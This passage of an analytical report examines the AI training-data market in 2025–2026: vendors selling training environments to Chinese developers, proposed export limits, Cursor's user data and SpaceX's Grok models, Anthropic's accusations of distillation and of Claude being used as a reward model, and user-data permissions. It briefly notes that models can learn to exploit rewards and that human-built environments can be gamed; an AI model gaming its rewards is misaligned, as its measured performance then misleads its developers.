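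Evidence about individual vendors varies:

- **Mercor.** ChinaTalk saw data indicating that it had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Chinese customers supplied about 2 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Forbes reported.
- **AfterQuery.** Chinese customers reportedly provide at least $50 million of its yearly revenue, about half of the total.
- **Surge.** Kourabi and Patel write that they "think" it sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and Forbes named Tencent as a customer.
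- For the other six, which include Turing, the evidence doesn't establish that all of them sold environments.

Some vendors declined to comment to Forbes, and others said only that they don't reveal their clients, according to a summary in its Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH (*Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*). Mercor evidently wants more of this business, since it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to attract Chinese developers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

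The figures reported so far add up to only about a fifth of the $500 million estimate. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so 2 percent of one quarter's revenue is less than about $12 million, or $49 million a year. AfterQuery adds $50 million. Either Surge and the others supply the rest, or the estimate is too high.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers save computing power by buying the same environments that Anthropic and OpenAI have already used. New environments often have bugs or faulty rubrics, which a developer discovers only by running a model in them. A study ChinaTalk cites found that generating attempts takes more than 70 percent of the time in this kind of training. It also needs a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack.

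The saving differs from that share, because a developer that buys a proven environment must still generate its own attempts to train on. It avoids trial runs in environments that turn out to be bad. If four in ten environments fail their trials, a buyer who knows which six are good saves 40 percent of the trial runs and the price of the four bad environments, but must still do the full main training run. Tasks whose difficulty suits a stronger American model may also be too hard for the buyer's model to learn from.

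Exclusive contracts don't fully prevent vendors from using what they learned on one client's project in their work for another. A vendor that can't resell its replica of PowerPoint can build a similar one for the next client without repeating its mistakes. ChinaTalk notes that Surge's website advertises environments made by "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

Kourabi and Patel believe that access to Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They are well informed about the industry, but they don't compare either model with a version trained without the purchased data. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes a report in which the advocacy group CASE makes a similar argument about the later Kimi K3. Purchased data could explain a model's strength, but so could good engineering,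 more computing power or distillation (training on another model's answers).

### The dispute over restrictions

The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China but hardly regulates sales of training data. The Justice Department already bars companies from selling Americans' personal data to China in bulk, and Dagher proposes extending that programme to expert-written reasoning and training environments. Under the proposal, vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owns any other customer and what it plans to train. Open datasets would be exempt. Dagher thinks the rule would be enforceable because a few vendors dominate the market and each serves a handful of well-known customers.

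CASE also wants targeted limits on sales and closer scrutiny of vendors with federal contracts. Surge, for instance, has worked for the US Air Force and Army. Its customers reportedly also include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, a label Tencent disputes. Representative Michael McCaul has gone further and said vendors must stop working for China if they want government contracts.

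China's state-run newspaper Global Times replies in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* that such pressure would split the industry, raise everyone's costs and push China toward self-reliance. Forbes BiH reports a different objection, that restrictions could strengthen the few largest American companies. Some of the security concerns also go beyond the evidence. ChinaTalk warned about environments for cybersecurity and biology but did not establish that the reported sales included any.

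The effect of a ban would depend largely on how quickly Chinese developers could replace the American data they buy. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* says that China has no full-fledged data industry of its own, and Lambert came to a similar view after visiting most of the country's leading developers in 2026. Investors are trying to change that. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that a Chinese competitor to Surge reached that valuation on only $30 million of orders. Those orders are 6 percent of the reported spending on American data, so a ban would probably hurt Chinese developers at first, but it would also give Chinese data start-ups customers they need.

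bayesiansapien (2026) quotes Lambert as saying that ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labelling teams. A ban would therefore hit smaller developers harder. Lambert also says that researchers at Chinese developers often build environments themselves because those for sale are poor. China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted companies about limiting exports of their training data, so China may impose restrictions too.

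### Does the market spread good signals?

The market appears to spread training tasks among developers with a delay. The newest tasks go to developers that can pay for exclusive rights or build their own, and cheaper versions reach others later. Environments also lose value as models improve, which gives vendors a reason to sell them widely before they become too easy. Foody says that Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made datasets to sell to several buyers, and that newer developers tend to choose these.

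Building in-house works against this spread. OpenAI is assembling its own team to produce human data, and xAI has hired tutors directly since it was founded. This keeps their plans private and saves them the vendor's margin, which was 33 percent of revenue at Mercor in the second quarter of 2026. Recruiting people and checking their work reduces the saving, and Foody argues that a vendor does both more efficiently at scale. Google owns programs such as Docs and Sheets and doesn't have to copy them, an advantage that is harder to buy.

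Supply is concentrated as well. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market. Anthropic seems to be trying to avoid depending on any one vendor. According to Kourabi and Patel, it works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a start-up's first customer, probably because it hopes competition will lower prices. But it often asks these start-ups for exclusive contracts, so new suppliers don't necessarily make more environments available to other buyers.

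Some companies share environments openly. Prime Intellect, for example, runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can find them, and pays people to build new ones. Open access lets small teams train without a vendor and lets outsiders inspect the graders, but it doesn't ensure that the graders are good. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most people who build copies of websites have an AI write them without much checking, and that many of the copies are too buggy to use.

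Automation has gone furthest in code. SWE-rebench, described by Kourabi and Patel, starts with about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 public repositories. A language model works out how to install each project, and software then runs the same before-and-after check as SWE-bench. This and other filters leave 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes. SWE-smith creates more tasks per repository by planting bugs in working code and keeping those that make an existing test fail.

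DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Buying that many at the usual prices would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. However, automated tasks miss the same errors as the tests they rely on. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, Zhan argues that any environment built on human opinion can be gamed, so only signals from the physical world will last.

Outside code, the grader is the hard part. Foody says that a leading model such as Claude Fable can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes, and might get half of them wrong. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells human expertise, but judges' difficulties with research proposals suggest the same thing. A weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one. Automation may therefore help developers that are catching up more than those in front, who will still need people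 to write tasks that their best models fail.

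## Rivalry over user data and over grading by competitors' models, 2025 to 2026

A company with enough money can buy training tasks and hire experts, but it is much harder to get millions of daily users, who show where the model fails by what they keep and what they complain about. Many investors think this feedback gives popular products a lasting advantage, which they call a data flywheel.

### The feedback-loop argument

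The argument has five steps, and each one requires something.

1. More people use the product, so the company gets more feedback. It has to be able to record what people do and have permission to train on it.
2. The company turns the feedback into rewards. It has to read people's actions correctly and notice when the model learns to exploit the reward.
3. Training on those rewards improves the model. This takes computing power and a base model good enough to benefit.
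4. The better model attracts more users. People have to notice the improvement and be able to switch, and a rival's lower price mustn't outweigh it.
5. The lead lasts. This requires that rivals can't get an equally good signal some other way.

The loop can also work at every step and still produce only a small lead. Suppose that 10 percent more users give a company 10 percent more feedback, that this makes its model 1 percent better, and that a 1 percent better model attracts 3 percent more users. A 10 percent lead in users then adds 3 percentage points to itself the first time round, 0.9 the second time and 0.27 the third. If g is the fraction of a lead that each round reproduces, here 0.3, a starting lead L grows to

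L / (1 − g)

and stops there, at about 14 percent in this example. The lead keeps growing only if g is at least 1, which would require a 1 percent better model to attract at least 10 percent more users.

Diminishing returns lower g as data accumulates. If each doubling of the data adds only about 1.1 percentage points to a reward model's accuracy, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, a rival with an eighth of the data would be three doublings behind, a gap of about 3.3 points.

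### Cursor: users first, then a model

Cursor's history comes closest to testing the argument, because the company had users before it had its own model. Programmers ran its editor with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and its annual recurring revenue reached $100 million in under two years. Then Anthropic began to take Cursor's customers with its own coding agent, Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*. Sacra's investor research piece *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* describes Cursor declaring a state of emergency and making it a priority to train its own model.

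Cursor had years of records of programmers accepting and rejecting code, but it still lost ground to a company with a stronger model. This suggests that user feedback alone is not enough to stop a competitor from overtaking it.

Cursor's live training loop, which made Composer's edits last slightly longer, also started from another company's work. The Decoder describes Composer as a tweaked version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Using a Chinese model has become a political problem. In November 2026, Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reported that, according to a congressional report, Cursor was considering moving away from Chinese models.

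Cursor was also short of computing power. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX had merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February, and so controlled one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. SpaceX took an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and would reportedly pay $10 billion if it decided not to. The companies announced the all-stock purchase in June, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters, and Cursor (2026) confirmed on 14 August that it was complete.

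Cursor was already raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, so most of the price reflects what other investors thought the whole business was worth, not the value of its data alone. PitchBook (2026), which analyses deals for investors, names the data flywheel as one of the things SpaceX was paying for, along with Cursor's model and its distribution.

In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares, SpaceX describes a different version of the loop, a "self-reinforcing advantage" that starts with cheaper computing, which leads to better models and more users. SpaceX also cites exclusive data, in the form of about 350 million posts a day on its social network X, but writes that the main limits on AI are physical: chips, data centres and electricity.

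### What Grok's results show

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026, before the purchase was complete. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how people and agents work with code.

Cursor describes the reinforcement learning separately and barely mentions users there. Engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Many of the problems had to be hard enough that even leading models failed. The user data therefore seems to have served mainly as material to learn from, with most of the rewards coming from tasks that Cursor made for the purpose. If so, Grok 4.5 is better evidence about the value of records of work than about users as graders.

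It is weak evidence even for that. Grok 4.5 had a different base from Cursor's previous model, new environments and a broader mix of data that included science problems and research papers, and Cursor now had access to SpaceX's chips. Cursor has not published results for a copy trained without the user data. It also left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the comparison because the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size.

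The later Grok 4.7 has the same problem. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* credits a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted toward problems that take many hours. Some of the scores it reports, in percent, are:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software) | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
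| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long tasks in a terminal) | 20.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0 | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

Grok 4.7 trails Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 20 points on terminal work and by 5.5 points on Cursor's own benchmark, although data from programmers should help most with programming. Its clearest leads are in law and electrical engineering. The purpose-built tasks are more likely to explain those leads than records of people editing code. The comparison can't show that Cursor's data was useless, because Grok might have scored lower on the software tests without it, and Anthropic has coding customers of its own.

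Separating the causes would require two training runs with the same base model, environments and compute, one with Cursor's user data and one with ordinary code instead.

Outsiders also don't know what the trillions of tokens contain. *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, a post on the small blog Onyx Digital, found in SpaceX's filings that the agreement to work together on Grok dates from April, four months before SpaceX owned Cursor. The filings don't specify whether the data included prompts, private code or the work of business customers.

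In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers had found a potential problem over the summer. Cursor was then developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August. The fact that staff investigated doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

### Claude as another company's grader

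A developer that lacks users can get feedback from a rival's model instead. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude to improve their own models, against its terms and its ban on commercial use from China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and said it had identified each company with high confidence.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
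|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |

Most of this was ordinary distillation. Grading is different because Claude only judges text written by the developer's own policy. Anthropic writes that DeepSeek's grading tasks "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". This trains the policy toward answers Claude rates highly, even if the training data contains none of Claude's text.

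Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubted that the campaigns had mattered as much as Anthropic implied. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a new model and thought they probably came from a small team that most of the company didn't know about. But he estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens that developers could build the same way.

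Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a good teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict. He also points out that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which needs on-policy data, meaning data generated by the model being trained. A developer therefore can't substitute Claude's rollouts for those of its own model, and generating its own rollouts takes most of the computing.

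That last objection holds for copied answers but not for grading, because the policy writes its own rollouts and only the score comes from outside. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was grading responses during a live training run, because the access was so scattered. He is probably right, since at 512 attempts per step, 150,000 scores would cover fewer than 300 of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

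However, a developer can also collect the scores first and train a reward model to predict them, after which it no longer needs Claude. For that purpose, 150,000 exchanges would be a substantial number, since Anthropic trained its own early assistant with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. But it is unknown how many of DeepSeek's exchanges were grading tasks, so the total doesn't show whether DeepSeek collected enough scores to train a reward model.

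Anthropic's main reply to this kind of doubt is that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Evidently MiniMax's staff thought the newest outputs were worth having. Anthropic goes further and says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no measurement of this. Measuring it would require comparing a model trained with Claude's outputs to one trained without them, which only the accused companies could do.

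A reader of Interconnects objected that Chinese developers publish their methods and release their models, so Anthropic's engineers can learn from them too. Researchers around the world now use DeepSeek's GRPO, for example.

### Terms against training competitors

Developers use contracts to try to stop rivals from using their models as graders. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, and OpenAI's terms have a similar restriction. But a developer can rarely see what customers do with its models' outputs, so these disputes tend to depend on who owns the customer.

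Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering buying the company, a purchase it never completed. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major release, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Benchmarking a rival's model can show a company what to improve in its own, though this is different from training on the rival's answers.

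OpenAI then took similar action against Cursor. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November 2026 and would not provide new ones in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Musk called this standard practice in the industry.

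OpenAI had another reason for concern that it didn't mention. A tool that offers several companies' models can record how the same programmers react to each one, so its owner could learn which tasks a rival's model handles badly without copying any of its answers.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of its users. Anthropic instead promised Cursor more computing capacity for Claude. The company also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which it reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month for data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

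OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came instead of carrying out its threat. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). (SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build two days earlier.) The agreement adds protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has explained what those protections are.

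Lambert expects people to find ways around such restrictions and train on the outputs for as long as developers sell access to their best models. A company could instead keep its best model for its own products, but he doubts any leading developer will do so soon, since selling access is a basic part of the business.

### Whose work the companies may train on

The first step of the feedback loop depends on permission, and companies ask individuals for it on quite different terms from businesses. The settings for four coding tools were as follows:

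| Tool | When the company may train on a person's work | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (from April 2026) | Individual plans, unless the user opts out | After opting out, and on business plans |
| Cursor (September 2026) | With Privacy Mode off | With Privacy Mode on |
| Claude Code (January 2026) | If the user allows it; kept for five years | If the user refuses; kept for 30 days |
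| Codex, from OpenAI (January 2026) | If the user allows it | If the user refuses |

According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company does not train on stored private repositories. But if an individual uses Copilot inside one, GitHub may train on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets from that session. It may also share this data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model developers for training their own models.

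According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, if a user turns Privacy Mode off, the company can use their codebase, prompts and editor actions to "train our models". ConductAtlas, a website that keeps dated copies of such policies, recorded the same wording on 9 September, after the purchase. The policy was written for an independent company, and now that Cursor and SpaceX train Grok together, "our models" may cover more than some users expected.

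*The Coding Agent Data Deal* found in January that none of the major coding agents let ordinary users delete an individual transcript from the company's servers. A person whose agent had read a medical record by accident could only switch off training and wait for the transcript to expire, or close the account. The essay speculates that subscriptions may be cheap partly because companies get this data in return.

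Because of these exclusions, the company with the most users doesn't always have the most feedback. Suppose one company handles five million coding sessions a day, and 60 percent come from businesses that forbid training on their data. If individuals who opt out account for half of the rest, the company can train on one million. A rival with two million sessions, all from individuals, can train on 1.5 million if a quarter of the sessions come from people who opt out.

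Users have to trust much of what companies say about how they handle data. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, deleted customer data after its coding tool had uploaded far more than it needed. In one test, the tool needed 192 kilobytes but sent 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). It was unclear how customers could check that the data was gone. Agreements can also change, as when Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, even though several business customers had agreements under which it kept nothing.

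After OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that the company had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. He had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that his prompts to the tool could not have influenced its model, Live Science reported in September 2026.

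The other dispute concerned Anthropic's announcement that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that its biology team can't access users' transcripts and that Claude was not trained on them.

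Both companies may well be right. Similar ideas often occur to several people at once, and a single conversation is a tiny part of a training set. But the companies hold the records that could settle either case. Researchers who doubt the answers may stop using these tools for unpublished work, and the developers would lose some of their most expert feedback.

### Unequal access to public votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena's public voting did not put small and large developers on an equal footing. Developers whose models appear on the site more often collect more of its visitors' prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent, or an average of about 0.36 percent each.

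"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from the site, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The gain is large, but it applies to the kind of question that Arena's visitors ask.

Some companies could also test unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy ratings inflates the result. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

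LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors and understated the share of open models. It objected that the gain in win rate came from Arena-Hard, which a model grades, not from people's votes. It also said that private testing helps developers learn which version people like best, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to submit more models.

The point about Arena-Hard is fair, and it limits what the experiment can show about the public ranking. The defence of private testing is only partly right. When versions really differ, choosing the best one gives people a better model, but part of its winning score is still luck. Ranking the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice would remove that part, but it wouldn't change who receives the most data.

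### The court order on Google's search data

The best evidence that a feedback loop can protect a market leader comes from web search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in a case brought by the US government that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that Google's larger audience gave it more data, which improved its results and drew in more users and advertisers. Google gathered as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years.

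In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share part of its search index, and some data on how people interact with its results, with "qualified competitors". Mehta treated AI chatbots as emerging rivals to search, so the order also matters to their developers. Google does not have to share its advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to delay the data sharing until the appeal was over. The government also appealed in February because it had wanted stronger remedies.

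Search may be a poor guide to language models, though. Many searches are rare, and clicks on one obscure query do little to help a search engine answer another. A language model that learns to check a file before editing it can do so in any project, so it may need far fewer examples. Mehta's ruling describes a possible example of this, a newer Google ranking system that uses a language model and gave better results than earlier systems after learning from a hundredth of the data.

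### Testing the argument

The gains that companies have measured from live feedback are small. Composer's edits, for example, stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often. Such gains could add up if a company repeated them every week, but only to a limit. If 80 percent of edits stayed to begin with, ten such improvements would bring the figure to 100 percent, and the model might still fail at tasks nobody had asked it to do.

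Purchased tasks have produced much larger gains than user data has, as when Mercor's tasks improved GLM 4.7's performance in corporate law. The two results measure different things, but they suggest that a company entering a new field would do better to start with experts than to wait for users. These experts can also be its own staff. Shopify's product experts wrote the rubric behind its agent's rewards, and Cursor's engineers decided how to verify the tasks that trained Grok 4.5.

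Rivals have not fallen steadily behind. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, even though their developers cannot see what people do in ChatGPT or Claude Code. Some of their progress probably comes from distillation, which is another way to get a good signal without having the users.

Having more users brings some advantages that money can't easily replace. A company with 100 times as many users can detect improvements a tenth as large in the same time, which matters once the easy gains are gone. It can also learn faster. If most of Cursor's five-hour training cycle is spent collecting data, a company with a tenth of the traffic would need about two days per cycle, and its data would be older by the time it trained. Faster learning helps most with things that change quickly or depend on the product, such as when to interrupt a programmer.

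The value of exclusive workflows is harder to assess. Nobody sells a record of how a particular bank closes its accounts or how an engineering team recovers from a failed release, and an outside expert can only partly reconstruct one. If models can learn things from these records that they can't learn from purchased tasks, the developers whose agents do the work will have training data their rivals can't buy. But much of this work happens under business contracts that forbid training on it. Access to the most valuable data may therefore depend less on how many customers a developer has than on whether it can persuade them to change those contracts.
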